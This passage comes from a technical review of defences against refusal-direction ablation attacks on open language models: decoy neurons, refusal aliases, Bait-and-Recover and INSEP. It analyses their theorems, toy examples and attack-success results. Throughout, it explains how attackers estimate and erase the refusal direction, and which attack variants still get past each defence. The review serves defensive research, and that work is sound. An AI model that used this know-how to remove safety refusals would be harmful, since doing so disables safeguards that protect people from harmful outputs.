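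Their explanation, that the refusal signal now covers more dimensions, is plausible, but there is another. The attack estimates the refusal direction from activations in the prompt, before the answer begins. At that point, a model with ordinary training is about to refuse, but one trained on extended refusals is about to write an overview and declines only later. Refusal might still depend on a single direction that the estimate misses because it appears later, and the experiment can't distinguish between these two explanations.

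### Varied openings and stable rank

Labunets gives a more exact account of why uniform refusals are fragile. When a model learns to begin a refusal with a particular word, training pushes its final activation towards that word's vector. If every refusal begins with "I", training pushes the activation for every harmful prompt in nearly the same way, so the changes accumulate along one direction.

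Stable rank measures this concentration. Let M be a table with one row per harmful prompt, containing that prompt's activation minus the harmless average, so that the rows average to d. Then

sr(M) = (sum of squares of all entries in M) / (the largest part of that sum that lies along any one direction)

Suppose there are four prompts and two numbers per activation. If all four rows are (4, 0), the sum of squares is 64, all along one direction, so the stable rank is 1. If two rows are (4, 0) and two are (0, 4), no direction accounts for more than 32 of the 64, so the stable rank is 2. In the second case d is (2, 2), and ablating it turns the rows into (2, −2) and (−2, 2), leaving half the original sum of squares. In general, ablating one direction can remove at most 1 divided by the stable rank of the sum of squares. Labunets found stable ranks of only about 1 to 3 in OLMo 2 1B, a small open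 model from the Allen Institute for AI.

The stable rank of the first words is one divided by the share of the most common word. It is 1 if all refusals open with the same word and 8 if eight openings are equally common. To test whether this variety carries over to the activations, Labunets took 40 harmless chemistry questions that the model normally answers and trained it to refuse them, using between 1 and 16 different openings. He compared the versions when each first refused at least 60% of the questions. More openings gave a higher stable rank, and ablation then removed fewer refusals. Over all of training, the largest drop that ablation caused was 55 percentage points with 8 openings and 37.5 with 16, a difference of seven refusals on 40 questions.

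The same account could partly explain why extended refusals succeed. They open with an overview of the topic, so their first words vary from prompt to prompt.

But stable rank doesn't fully determine how vulnerable a model is. Labunets also compared OLMo checkpoints from successive stages of training. Ablation removed far fewer refusals after the first stage of instruction training than after later stages, although the stable ranks were similar. He tested only this one small model, did not study attacks on several directions, and considers varied openings unlikely to be a complete defence.

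### What a new estimate can still find

None of these methods brings the average activations of the two groups together. A model that refuses harmful requests and helps with harmless ones has to process them differently, and training it to do so more reliably may well push the averages further apart. As long as the averages differ, an attacker can repeat the calculation to get a new d.

Abu Shairah and colleagues found that ablation shrank the distance between the averages by 26 to 38% in the original models, but by only 10 to 18% in those with extended refusals. They think this is why refusal survived. It can't be the whole reason, because the original models kept at least 62% of their distance and still stopped refusing most requests. The remaining distance could also be used to estimate the direction a second time.

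But a direction that separates the groups may not control refusal, so a new estimate may not work. Attacks using directions computed before DeepRefusal training succeeded on at most 1.3% of harmful requests in each of Xie and colleagues' four retrained models. Attacks using a direction computed after training never succeeded in Gemma 7B, but succeeded on 36.9% of requests in Llama 2 7B.

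## Misleading the estimator with decoy directions

Decoy Direction Optimization (DDO), which Muhamed and colleagues published in September 2026, leaves refusal as it is and interferes with the attacker's estimate of the refusal direction. It adds a large decoy signal on harmful prompts, so that an attacker who ablates the difference in means should mostly remove something that refusal doesn't need. Its developers report that DDO cut the attack success rate of ablation from 85.1% to 1.8% in Llama 3 8B, and that the rate was also below 10% in five other model families. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe DDO in *INSEP* but did not test it, because it appeared after they had run their experiments.

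### How a decoy neuron works

The decoys sit in the feed-forward networks. In most current models, a neuron there takes two weighted sums of the activation, passes one of them through a smooth switch called a gate, multiplies the results and writes the product into the residual stream along a fixed output vector. DDO looks for a neuron with a very short output vector, since such a neuron contributes little to the model. It then makes both weighted sums read the refusal direction and makes the neuron write along a decoy direction u. If a is the activation's coordinate along the refusal direction, the neuron adds

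s · βa² · σ(βa) · u

where β and s control the strength and σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. For clearly positive a, σ is close to 1 and the neuron writes about sβa² units. For clearly negative a it writes almost nothing.

With β = 1.25 and s = 1, a coordinate of 4 produces 19.9 units of decoy, a coordinate of 2 produces 4.6 and a coordinate of 1 produces 1.0. The shift is therefore large for harmful requests and small for harmless requests with a faint refusal signal. The main version of DDO edits one neuron per layer in a limited range of layers, for a total of nine neurons in Llama 3 8B. The edits are part of the weights, so the published model runs at its normal speed.

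The defender needs the refusal direction and computes it with the same estimator as the attacker, a difference in means over 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts on the original model. Any contamination in that estimate becomes part of the decoy's trigger. For example, if the harmful prompts are disproportionately about chemistry, harmless chemistry questions will also weakly trigger the decoy.

The edit can either replace the neuron's original weights or add to them. Replacement gives a cleaner decoy but removes the neuron's original function. The formula above is exact only for replacement. Muhamed and colleagues could not predict which version a model would tolerate. Replacement worked better in four of seven models and addition in the other three. In GLM-4, the attack succeeded 2% of the time with replacement and 48% with addition. In Mistral 7B, it succeeded 42% of the time with replacement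 and 0% with addition. In Gemma 2, replacement made the model incoherent.

### Four losses

A decoy direction starts out as a random vector at right angles to the refusal direction. DDO then improves it by gradient descent while the rest of the model stays fixed. The training minimises a weighted sum of four losses:

1. The refusal loss is high when the defended model is unlikely to produce a refusal to a harmful prompt.
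2. The retention loss measures how far the model's predictions on harmless prompts have moved from those of the original model.
3. The confusion loss simulates the attack. It computes a new difference in means on the defended model, ablates it and measures how much the model's predictions change as a result.
4. The first-word loss is high when "Sure" or "Here" is a more likely first word than "I", "Sorry" or "cannot".

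The fourth loss prevents the model from satisfying the other losses by beginning "Sure, I'd be happy to" and switching to a refusal mid-sentence. Once a model has written "Sure", it may well go on to comply.

After every step, the training makes the decoy directions orthogonal again to the estimated refusal direction and to one another. A run takes about two minutes on one A100 GPU. The strengths β and s, the range of layers and several training settings are chosen by a search of 15 runs for each weight-editing method.

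The confusion loss rewards any decoy that leaves the model's output unchanged under ablation, for whatever reason. It has no term for alignment with refusal, so we can't conclude from the trained decoys' success alone that they work by hiding the refusal direction.

### Placing decoys before refusal

Muhamed and colleagues recommend placing the decoys at or before the layers that cause refusal. To find those layers, they ablated the difference in means at one layer at a time and counted a layer as causal if the refusal rate fell by more than 10%. They used only 16 harmful prompts, so two fewer refusals were enough to count a layer as causal.

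Decoys among the causal layers can damage refusal even without an attack. With decoys inside the causal range, the share of harmful requests that drew a recognisable refusal fell from 93% to 68% in Gemma 2 and from 96% to 72% in GLM-4. Neither share changed when the decoys were placed before that range. Placement made little difference in Yi and Llama 2. In Qwen3, placement also affected the attack, which succeeded 80% of the time with decoys inside the range and 35% with decoys before it.

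Normalisation may be one reason for the damage. Each layer rescales the activation to a standard size before using it, so a large decoy shrinks the refusal component. The layers that turn this component into a refusal may then receive too little of it.

The final designs follow the recommendation only loosely. All the decoys come before the causal range in only two of the seven models, Llama 2 and Qwen3. In Llama 3, most of the edited layers fall within that range, although many layers in it are not causal. Mistral's rate of recognisable refusals fell from 58% to 18% with the better placement, yet its attack success rate was 0%. Mistral may therefore have been failing to give useful harmful answers rather than refusing, although the refusal count relies on stock phrases and may miss refusals worded differently.

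### What the theorems limit

The mathematical case for DDO consists of two theorems about a single layer and token position. Let C be a matrix whose columns are differences between harmful and harmless activations. For the ordinary difference in means, C has one column, d. An attacker with more columns can ablate the k strongest directions in C. The k-th singular value, σₖ(C), is the strength of the weakest of these directions.

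Let R be the refusal subspace, meaning the set of directions through which refusal works. The overlap between the ablated directions and R is 0 if they are at right angles and 1 if they share a direction. When the attacker ablates only d and refusal has only one axis, the overlap is simply the size of the cosine between them. Theorem 1 gives an upper limit:

overlap ≤ (strength of the refusal part of C) / σₖ(C)

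The proof uses the fact that each ablated direction is a weighted combination of the columns of C, divided by a singular value. So its refusal part can be no larger than the refusal part of C divided by that singular value, and the smallest singular value in use sets the limit. When d is the only column of C, the limit is exact, because the overlap is the length of d's refusal part divided by the length of d.

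Theorem 2 applies this to decoys. It splits C into the part written by the decoys and a remainder. Let σₖ(A) be the strength of the k-th decoy mode, where a mode is an independent pattern in how the decoys respond across prompts. Let ρ be the strength of the remainder and ρ_R the strength of the remainder's refusal part. If the decoy directions are at right angles to one another and to all of R, and σₖ(A) is greater than ρ, then

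overlap ≤ ρ_R / (σₖ(A) − ρ)

The decoys add nothing to the numerator because they have no refusal part. By Weyl's inequality, the remainder can weaken a decoy mode by at most ρ, which gives the denominator.

The requirement about R is stricter than what DDO enforces, because the training only keeps the decoys at right angles to one estimated refusal direction. If refusal has several dimensions, as the cones found by Wollschläger and colleagues suggest, a decoy could meet this constraint and still lie partly inside R.

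From Theorem 2, Muhamed and colleagues derive an effective decoy rank: the number of decoy modes strong enough to keep the overlap below a chosen tolerance ε. A mode counts if its strength exceeds

ρ + ρ_R/ε

Suppose the remainder has a strength of 4, all of it refusal signal, and the tolerance is 0.5. Then a mode's strength must exceed 4 + 4/0.5 = 12. The rank is the largest number of directions an attacker can ablate at once while the guarantee still holds.

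A defender can't raise this number freely, because large decoys disturb the model. If the squares of the mode strengths can sum to at most B², k equal modes can each have strength at most B/√k. With B = 20, two modes can have strength 14.1 each, above the threshold of 12, but three equal modes would have only 11.5 each, so none would count. If the defender expects an attack on a single direction, one mode of strength 20 is best, because it limits the overlap to 4/(20 − 4) = 0.25, while two modes of 14.1 allow up to 0.39.

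Adding neurons doesn't add modes if they all read the same refusal coordinate. Their outputs then rise and fall together, so they form one strong mode however many directions they write along. DDO can therefore give groups of neurons slightly different directions to read. When four neurons shared one read direction, the strongest mode in Llama 3 was 145 times as strong as the second. When each read a different direction, the ratio fell to 15, which still left one mode dominant, but the strongest mode also shrank from 339 to 83.

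The attack experiments give mixed support for the trade-off. Muhamed and colleagues ablated increasing numbers of directions from defended versions of Llama 3 and measured attack success in percent:

| Directions ablated | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reader, first experiment | 10 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | – |
| Four readers, first experiment | 27 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | – |
| One reader, second experiment | 4 | 16 | 21 | 29 | 39 | 79 |

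As the theory predicts, four readers protected less well than one against the ablation of a single direction. The drop from 5% to 2% at 16 directions, which Muhamed and colleagues also count as confirmation, is a difference of only a few answers. In the first experiment, the one-reader version resisted the ablation of two directions better than the ablation of one, although it should have had only one strong mode. This doesn't contradict Theorem 2, which gives only an upper limit on overlap, so an attack beyond the effective rank may still miss refusal. The results of the second experiment look much closer to what one would expect. The two one-reader versions may have read the activation in slightly different ways, but that isn't enough to explain the gap between 5% and 39% at 16 directions.

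### Why a small overlap is not enough

Overlap compares directions, but the defender cares about whether the model still refuses. Muhamed and colleagues connect the two by assuming that compliance rises by at most a fixed multiple of the overlap. Their proofs don't establish this assumption, and a small example shows why it needs justification. The example's numbers are invented, not taken from their paper.

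In the toy model of refusal, topic and an unused third axis, a decoy of 20 on the third axis moves the harmful average from (4, 1, 0) to (4, 1, 20) and leaves the harmless average at zero, so

d = (4, 1, 20)

and its length is 20.4. The cosine between d and the refusal axis falls from 0.97 to 4/20.4 = 0.20. Going by the overlap alone, the attacker has almost missed refusal.

But ablating d from the average harmful activation, (4, 1, 20), leaves (0, 0, 0). This removes all of the average refusal signal, because ablating d always makes the two averages equal where the attacker computed d. As in the earlier example of a direction with a cosine of only 0.3, the activation's large projection onto d makes up for the small cosine, since 0.196 × 20.4 = 4. A stronger decoy would reduce the cosine and increase the projection by the same factor.

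Refusal survives the ablation only if a later layer writes it again. Suppose a later layer detects the danger from information the ablation left intact and adds 4 units of refusal, (4, 0, 0), with no decoy. Ablating the same d from this new signal leaves a refusal coordinate of 3.85. If the model had never used a decoy, the attacker would have ablated (4, 1, 0) instead, leaving 0.24.

The usual attack ablates a direction at every layer. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) explains that this stops the model from writing to that direction anywhere. In an undefended model, the ablated direction is close to the refusal direction, so later layers can't restore refusal. In the defended toy model, the ablated direction is mainly the decoy, so the model can still write to the refusal axis almost freely. This would also explain why placing the decoys early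 helps, since more of the layers that write refusal then come after them.

In the tests by Muhamed and colleagues, the attacker computed a separate direction for each layer, but this hardly changes the example. After the later layer writes its 4 units, the harmful average in the intact defended model is (8, 1, 20). Ablating that direction from the new signal leaves 3.45, compared with 0.06 without the decoy. The attacker measured every direction while the old refusal signal and the decoy were both present, but the earlier ablation removes both before the later one acts. An attacker who measured again with the first ablation in place would see the new refusal signal without the decoy, so repeated estimation is a much harder test for DDO.

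This is consistent with the theorems, which concern a fixed layer and limit only how closely the ablated directions align with refusal. They don't determine how much refusal signal the activation loses there or whether later layers restore it. The example works only if a later layer does restore it, which requires other evidence that the request is harmful. The separate harmfulness signal that Zhao and colleagues reported could provide that evidence. The decoy would give no protection if every later layer relied on the refusal coordinate that the attacker had erased.

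Muhamed and colleagues confirmed that the decoys mislead the estimate. In Qwen3, Mistral and Yi, the attacker's direction at the middle edited layers had a cosine between −0.05 and 0.05 with the original model's refusal direction. Using more prompts didn't help the attacker on Llama 3, where the success rate stayed between 6% and 12% as the number of prompts per group rose from 32 to 1,024. The defence therefore doesn't depend on sampling noise. These measurements agree with the theorems, but measuring the refusal coordinate in later layers during an attack would better explain why the model still refuses.

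### Which parts of the defence matter

The best evidence about the cause comes from removing parts of DDO. Muhamed and colleagues did this on Llama 3 8B and averaged attack success over four versions of the attack and three judge models. The last column gives the share of XSTest's harmless requests that the model fully answered before the attack. All figures are percentages.

| Version | Attack success | Harmless requests answered |
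|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 85.1 | 94.8 |
| Random decoy directions | 72.3 | 99.6 |
| No confusion loss | 43.2 | 82.0 |
| No first-word loss | 41.8 | 90.0 |
| No retention loss | 22.4 | 86.4 |
| Decoy added to the neuron's weights | 16.5 | 82.8 |
| Neurons chosen at random | 15.3 | 79.2 |
| Full DDO | 1.8 | 91.6 |

The row for random decoys is the most informative. Theorem 2 depends only on the decoys' strength and on their being perpendicular to refusal, and a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any small refusal subspace. If being nearly perpendicular were enough, random decoys should have worked about as well as trained ones of the same strength. They lowered attack success by only 13 points, and training lowered it by another 70. Training must therefore find decoys with some other useful property.

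How much training adds depends on the model. In another comparison, which used a single version of the attack, one judge and separately tuned strengths, random decoys held attack success to 42% on Llama 3, 10% on Qwen3 and 2% on Yi. On the other four models, attack success was between 18% and 53%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 72.3% in the table, but random decoys sometimes seem to be enough.

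One clue to the further property is that the version without the confusion loss did far better than random decoys, even though its training never simulated an attack. The remaining losses reward refusals to harmful prompts, so part of DDO's effect may come from decoys that themselves push the model towards refusing. The results without any attack fit this explanation. With DDO, the share of direct harmful requests that the model answered fell from 27% to 5% in Yi, from 41% to 6% in Mistral and from 26% to 0.3% in GLM-4, which would not have happened if the decoy signal were irrelevant to refusal. Muhamed and colleagues similarly suggest that, on jailbreak prompts, the decoy neurons partly restore a signal related to refusal.

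The confusion loss still accounts for a large part of the protection, since leaving it out raised attack success from 1.8% to 43.2%. The first-word loss mattered about as much. Some of its effect may come from how the judges classify answers, since a judge that relies mostly on the opening can classify as compliant a reply that starts by agreeing and then refuses. The comparison doesn't include a version without the refusal loss, which would have helped to show how much of the protection comes from a stronger tendency to refuse and how much from misleading the estimator.

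DDO made Llama 3 slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests. A defender can repair this with another ablation. Muhamed and colleagues estimate an over-refusal direction from harmless prompts that the model wrongly refuses and remove that direction from the weights. Afterwards the model answered 99.2% of the XSTest requests, more than the undefended model did, and the attack succeeded 1.0% of the time.

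### Why the linear decoys failed

Muhamed and colleagues also tried several linear edits on Llama 3, but ablation defeated all of them once the attacker had computed d on the edited model. The attack succeeded 92% of the time against a shear that added decoys in proportion to the refusal coordinate, 68% against an edit that rotated the refusal direction towards a different axis, and 86% against one that redirected harmful activations towards random targets. It succeeded about 80% of the time on the undefended model, so only the rotation offered any protection.

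Linear edits fail to mislead the estimator because they change the difference in means in the same way as the activations. If an edit turns every activation h into Mh, where M is a fixed matrix, the difference in means d becomes Md. Suppose d points along the refusal direction r, and refusal contributes a·r to each activation. After the edit, the contribution is a·Mr and the new estimate points along Mr, so ablating that direction removes the whole contribution from every prompt, whatever the value of a.

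A decoy neuron's squared response breaks this proportion. Suppose, ignoring topic, that two harmful prompts have refusal coordinates of 2 and 6. With a linear decoy five times as large as the refusal coordinate, their activations are (2, 10) and (6, 30), where the first number is refusal and the second is the decoy. The average is (4, 20), and if the harmless average is zero, d is also (4, 20). Both activations lie along d, so ablation reduces them to zero.

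A squared decoy of 1.25a² instead gives activations of (2, 5) and (6, 45), with d = (4, 25), so neither activation now lies along d. Ablation leaves refusal coordinates of 1.17 and −1.17, which necessarily still average zero. The milder request keeps more than half of its refusal signal, while the stronger request's signal becomes negative. At the layer where the attacker computes d, nonlinearity therefore changes which prompts lose their refusal signal but does not protect the average.

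Muhamed and colleagues also applied their linear edits, the shear and the rotation, at all layers, whereas DDO's decoys occupy a limited range of layers. With a shear at every layer, any later layer that writes 4 new units of refusal also writes the matching 20 units of decoy, so the new signal again lies along d and the attacker removes it completely. Refusal survived in the earlier example because the later layer wrote it without a decoy, and a linear decoy confined to early layers could produce the same result.

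Muhamed and colleagues conclude that DDO needs both its nonlinear gate and its training. Their experiments support the need for training, at least in most models. A fair test of the gate would compare DDO with a linear decoy in the same layers, trained with the same four losses. The gate does have the clear practical advantage of sparing harmless prompts. A linear decoy that wrote 20 units at a refusal coordinate of 4 would write 5 at a coordinate of 1, where the squared decoy writes only about 1.

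## Other ways to spoil the estimate

Three other defences from 2026 also target the averages that an attacker uses to compute the refusal direction. The toy model, whose three axes are refusal, topic and an unused one, shows how these defences differ from the decoys of Muhamed and colleagues. The numbers in this table are made up, and d is the attacker's estimate of the refusal direction.

| Defence | Effect on the signal | d | Cosine with the original refusal axis |
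|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | (4, 1, 0) | 0.97 |
| Decoy | adds a false signal | (4, 1, 20) | 0.20 |
| Refusal aliases | relabels the true signal | (0, 1, 4) | 0 |
| Bait-and-Recover | hides it, then restores it a layer later | (1, 1, 2) | 0.41 |
| INSEP | shrinks it | (0.1, 0.1, 0) | 0.71 |

A low cosine alone doesn't protect refusal, as the decoys showed. Refusal aliases and INSEP complicate this further, because the edited model may no longer use the original refusal axis.

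### Refusal aliases

Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, edits the matrices through which attention steps and feed-forward networks write to the residual stream, in the layers that affect refusal. For each matrix, Truong compares what it writes on harmful and harmless prompts and finds the main direction r of the difference. In the simplest version, the edit changes each output y to

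y ← y − r(r·y) + a(r·y)

where a is a random vector, the alias. The refusal part of the output, r·y, keeps its value but now lies along a. Truong draws each coordinate of a with a standard deviation of 0.025. In Llama 3 8B, with 4,096 numbers per activation, that makes the alias about 1.6 units long and nearly perpendicular to r. The relabelled signal is therefore somewhat stronger than the original, which was one unit long for the same value of r·y.

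Later layers would not process the alias correctly, so Truong also corrects the matrices that read from the stream. Each correction brings a matrix's outputs on the edited activations as close as possible to its original outputs. The corrections apply only along the few directions in which the edited activations are largest (8 in Llama and 16 in Gemma 2 9B), so any distortion outside them reaches the rest of the model.

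The edit is linear, which should make it vulnerable to ablation. Ablation largely defeated the linear rotation that Muhamed and colleagues tried, because the attacker's estimate rotates along with the refusal signal. A single alias has the same weakness. In the toy model, d has a cosine of 0 with the old refusal axis but 0.97 with the third axis, from which the corrected layers now read refusal. An attacker who computes d on the edited model would find the alias as easily as they would have found the original direction before the edit.

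Giving each edited matrix its own alias may work better. Suppose three layers each write 2 units of refusal. In the original model, they all write along one axis, so ablating that axis removes the signal everywhere. With three perpendicular aliases, the harmful average after the third layer is (2, 2, 2), with one number per alias. Ablating that direction throughout the model leaves (1.33, −0.67, −0.67) after the first layer, so the next layer still receives two-thirds of the first alias's signal. Nothing remains after the third layer. This suggests that separate aliases give only partial protection, and only to layers before the point where the attacker measures.

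Truong's results are also partial. The attacker in these tests computed d afresh on the defended model.

| | Llama 3 8B, original | Llama 3 8B, aliases | Gemma 2 9B, original | Gemma 2 9B, aliases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal score before ablation | 10.03 | 10.24 | 7.12 | 7.20 |
| Refusal score after ablation | 5.69 | 7.85 | −16.01 | −1.31 |
| MMLU (%) | 69.1 | 68.8 | 74.1 | 69.3 |
| Arithmetic problems (%) | 70.2 | 68.8 | 56.2 | 33.6 |

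After ablation, the aliases raised the score by 2.16 points in Llama and 14.70 points in Gemma. (Truong, in *LLM Abliteration Prevention Via Refusal Aliases*, a conference abstract of the same work, gives the same gains but names Llama 3.1 8B.)

These gains are hard to interpret because Truong gives no formula for the score. Higher values mean the model keeps more of its refusal. The published values run from about −18 to +10, so the score isn't a percentage, but it could be the log-odds of refusal (the logarithm of the chance of refusing divided by the chance of not refusing). If so, the undefended Llama would still refuse a typical harmful request more than 99% of the time after ablation, and 2.16 extra points would hardly matter. In Gemma, the aliases would have raised the chance of refusal from almost zero to about 21%. Whatever the score measures, the attack lowered it by 23 points in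 the undefended Gemma and by only 4 in Llama, so Gemma is the more informative test.

Counting the harmful answers after ablation would settle the matter. Truong reports attack success rates of about 1% with the aliases, but these rates were probably measured before ablation, because the undefended Gemma has a rate of 2% next to its score of −16.

The edit lowered Llama's performance only slightly, but Gemma lost 4.9 points on MMLU and 22.6 on arithmetic problems. Truong attributes the difference to the number of directions the edit replaces in each matrix, which was four in Gemma and one in Llama. Of four other defences compared, only AlphaSteer, which steers activations towards refusal, left Gemma with a higher score after ablation (0.88) than the edit did. AlphaSteer reduced Gemma's performance even more, with arithmetic down to 16.8%.

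### Bait-and-Recover

*Bait-and-Recover* (Gao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) distorts the residual stream in one layer, where the attacker is likely to measure it, and repairs it in the next. This relies on the attacker measuring activations at the output of a layer.

The bait is a small addition to a feed-forward network's output matrix. At the start of training, one part of it detects harmful prompts and writes against the refusal direction. Another part writes along a random direction perpendicular to refusal, which gives the next layer a signal to use in the repair. That layer has recovery additions on both of its output matrices. In the toy model, the bait might add (−3, 0, 2) to the harmful average of (4, 1, 0), so that the attacker measures (1, 1, 2). The recovery then adds (3, 0, −2), which restores (4, 1, 0).

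Training uses three losses:

1. The separability loss is the squared distance between the harmful and harmless averages at the bait layer, divided by the total variance of the two groups.
2. The visibility loss applies when the bait changes the stream by less than 20% of its original length.
3. The recovery loss measures how far the stream after the next layer is from its undistorted value.

The separability and visibility losses adjust only the bait, and the recovery loss adjusts only the recovery additions. Gao and colleagues call this gradient routing. Without this routing, the easiest way to lower the recovery loss would be to shrink the bait to nothing. They train baits on the odd-numbered layers first and then the even-numbered ones, so every layer in a long band from the middle of the model onwards has one.

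The test attack was Heretic, a public program by Philipp Emanuel Weidmann that automatically searches for edits that remove refusal but otherwise change the model little. Gao and colleagues measured the change on harmless prompts with KL divergence, which is zero when two models give identical next-token probabilities. They allowed edits with a divergence of up to 0.10 and recorded the lowest refusal rate any of them achieved on 100 harmful prompts. Averaged over four models, this minimum rose from 16.25% to 71.75%.

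The program can use one direction for the whole model, which Gao and colleagues call a global estimate, or a separate direction for each layer. The table gives the lowest refusal rate, in percent, for each kind of estimate before and after the defence. For each model, the headline figures are the lower of the global and per-layer rates.

| Model | Global estimate | Estimate per layer |
|---|---|---|
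| Qwen3 4B | 46 → 78 | 94 → 81 |
| Qwen3 8B | 11 → 60 | 99 → 88 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 5 → 67 | 22 → 82 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26 → 83 | 3 → 82 |
| Mean | 22 → 72 | 54.5 → 83.25 |

Gao and colleagues concede that global estimates are the defence's main remaining weakness. This is probably because a global attack needs a usable estimate from only one layer, and the early layers have no bait. An attack that uses a separate direction for each layer depends on the distorted measurements throughout the band. The defence nevertheless made this per-layer attack more successful on both Qwen models. The attack was so weak on the original Qwen models that the increase doesn't affect the overall result, but it shows that a distorted estimate can occasionally help the attacker more than an accurate one.

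An attacker who accepts more damage to the model also does better. When the damage limit was raised from 0.10 to 1.0, the average minimum refusal rate fell to 54% with the defence and 3.75% without it, and the defended Qwen3 8B refused only 33% of harmful requests. At a stricter limit of 0.05, the defended Qwen3 4B refused less often than the original, 78% against 97%.

In Qwen3 4B, the baits reduced separability at the bait layers by 25 to 46%, so the attacker still measures a clear difference between the groups. The protection probably depends less on hiding this difference than on how far the baits turn d, which separability doesn't measure.

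It may also depend on the recovery step, for the same reason that later layers matter to a decoy. In the toy model, ablating (1, 1, 2) from the recovery's contribution of (3, 0, −2) leaves a refusal coordinate of 3.17, so the recovery can restore refusal with little interference from the ablation. This works only if the recovery additions still respond to harmful prompts after the ablation removes the average difference left by the bait.

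Performance in ordinary use fell only slightly. Average accuracy fell by 0.1 points on a corrected version of MMLU and by 0.55 on an instruction-following test, although Gemma 3 1B lost 3.9 points on the second test. Gao and colleagues did not test attackers who use principal components, whitened differences or medians. A median would probably not help the attacker much, since it doesn't remove a shift that affects a whole group, but the other two estimators could give quite different directions.

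### Shrinking the difference with INSEP

Brugere and colleagues train the model until harmful and harmless prompts overlap along the direction that an attacker would compute. Let p = d̂·h be an activation's coordinate along that direction. Their measure of separability at a layer is

s = (mean(p | harmful) − mean(p | harmless))² / (var(p | harmful) + var(p | harmless))

Suppose three harmful prompts have coordinates of 3, 4 and 5 and three harmless ones have −1, 0 and 1. The gap is 4 and each variance is 2/3, so s = 16/(4/3) = 12. Halving all the activations leaves s at 12, so the model can't lower s by shrinking them all equally. Moving the harmful prompts' coordinates to 0, 1 and 2 lowers s to 0.75.

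But spreading both groups four times as widely around their old averages also lowers s to 0.75 and leaves d unchanged, so a low s doesn't guarantee that the attacker's estimate has become worse. At a middle layer of Llama 3.2 1B, INSEP reduced the gap from 2.13 to 0.09 and raised the standard deviation within the groups from 0.39 to 1.33, so s fell from about 15 to about 0.003. Of these two changes, only the smaller gap deprives the attacker of a signal.

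### Choosing the hardest prompts

A model could learn to make its activations for harmful and harmless prompts overlap on average while some kinds of request stay clearly separate. To prevent this, each training step draws 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts and selects the 64 of each that are most separable along one axis. The method has to fix this axis before selecting the prompts, because activations have so many dimensions that some direction separates almost any small set of prompts perfectly. Brugere and colleagues use the direction along which the harmful prompts lie furthest from the harmless average relative to the usual spread.

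Suppose each group has four candidates for two places. The harmful prompts have coordinates of 2, 4, 5 and 9 on the axis, and the harmless ones have −1, 0, 1 and 6. Over all eight prompts, s is 0.89. The best selection is 4 and 5 from the harmful prompts and −1 and 0 from the harmless ones, which gives s = 25/0.5 = 50. The harmful prompt at 9 is the most extreme, but including it would increase the variance enough to lower s.

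Brugere and colleagues sketch a proof that the best selection always takes a run of neighbouring values from each group. With 64 prompts to choose from 128 candidates, each group has 65 such runs, so the program can find the best pair by checking 65 × 65 = 4,225 combinations. Without this restriction, there are about 10³⁷ ways to choose 64 prompts from a single group.

### Keeping the behaviour

The training loss combines separability with three terms that preserve the model's behaviour:

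L = λ₁(s/s₀) + λ₂R + λ₃C + λ₄P

Here s is an average over several layers, s₀ is its value before training, and the λs are weights. R is low when the model is likely to reproduce its original refusals of harmful requests, and C is low when it is likely to reproduce its original answers to harmless ones. P is low when the model refuses even after the attacker has written an agreeable opening for its reply. Brugere and colleagues leave out the original model's mistakes, so the training never copies a harmful answer or a needless refusal.

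Like ReFAT, INSEP recomputes d̂ during training, in its case at every step, so the model can't satisfy the loss by moving the difference to another direction.

Without the behavioural terms, training could easily lower s by making the model process harmful and harmless requests identically. The model would then answer both or refuse both. Brugere and colleagues say that linear erasure has this flaw and would delete refusal along with the signal. That is likely if refusal depends on later layers using the erased difference and those layers aren't retrained, but it is too strong as a general claim because linear erasure leaves nonlinear traces. INSEP avoids the problem by adjusting the layers that produce refusal while it shrinks the signal, so that refusal comes to depend on something that ablating d can't remove.

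### What carries refusal afterwards

Measurements on Llama 3.2 1B narrow down what that might be. The squared distance between the averages fell from 5.06 to 0.05, so the distance fell by about 90%. The chance that a harmful prompt scores higher than a harmless one fell from 0.997 to 0.488 along d, which is no better than guessing, but was still 0.999 along the whitened direction.

This is consistent with the theorem that no linear classifier works when the groups' averages are equal, because here the averages are only nearly equal. If the groups differ by 0.2 along an axis where each has a standard deviation of 0.04, s along that axis is 12.5, but the axis contributes only 0.2 units to the length of d. Whitening finds small, consistent differences like this, which the difference in means mostly misses.

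An attacker could therefore ablate the whitened direction instead. Brugere and colleagues tried this and scored the answers for harm on a scale from 0 to 1. On the undefended model, ablating the whitened direction gave a score of 0.40, compared with 0.54 for the difference in means. On the defended model, both attacks gave scores below 0.04. In the original model, the whitened direction already separates the groups at the first layer, before any processing related to refusal, so it seems to track what the prompts are about.

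These tests rule out one obvious basis for refusal but don't identify the actual one. Refusal could depend on a nonlinear combination of features, and nonlinear classifiers still separated the groups. It could also depend on earlier tokens, because the separability loss covers only the last token of the prompt and later layers can access earlier tokens through attention.

Using more prompts would probably not fix the attacker's estimate. Directions computed from separate sets of 300 prompts had an average cosine of 0.99 in the original model and about 0.8 in the defended one. Noise would give a cosine near zero, so the average difference between the groups is still fairly consistent in the defended model, but it is small and refusal doesn't depend on it. The defence also worked when the attacker took prompts from a collection that INSEP had not used in training. The groups were then slightly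 easier to tell apart along d (0.65), but ablation produced a harm score of only 0.033, compared with 0.489 for the undefended model.

### How much the separability loss contributes

INSEP also gives the model a good deal of practice in refusing, which might protect it even if the averages stayed apart. Brugere and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5 7B with parts of the method removed and attacked each version with ordinary ablation:

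| Version | Harm after ablation (0 to 1) | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.80 | 99% |
| Full INSEP | 0.05 | 100% |
| Prompts and layers chosen at random | 0.11 | 99% |
| No separability loss | 0.38 | 100% |
| No loss for harmless answers (C) | 0.03 | 59% |

Without the separability loss, harm still fell from 0.80 to 0.38, more than half of the full reduction. The separability loss accounted for the rest, and the adversarial selection made a smaller difference. The separability loss added nothing against the affine edit of Marshall and colleagues, where harm was 0.05 with it and 0.04 without. The version without C had the lowest harm score in the table only because it often produced broken text.

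Brugere and colleagues acknowledge that the attackers' prompts in their main tests came largely from the same collections as the training prompts. They also shrank the difference along only one direction at a time. They suggest that shrinking it along several at once would be better, but have not tried it.

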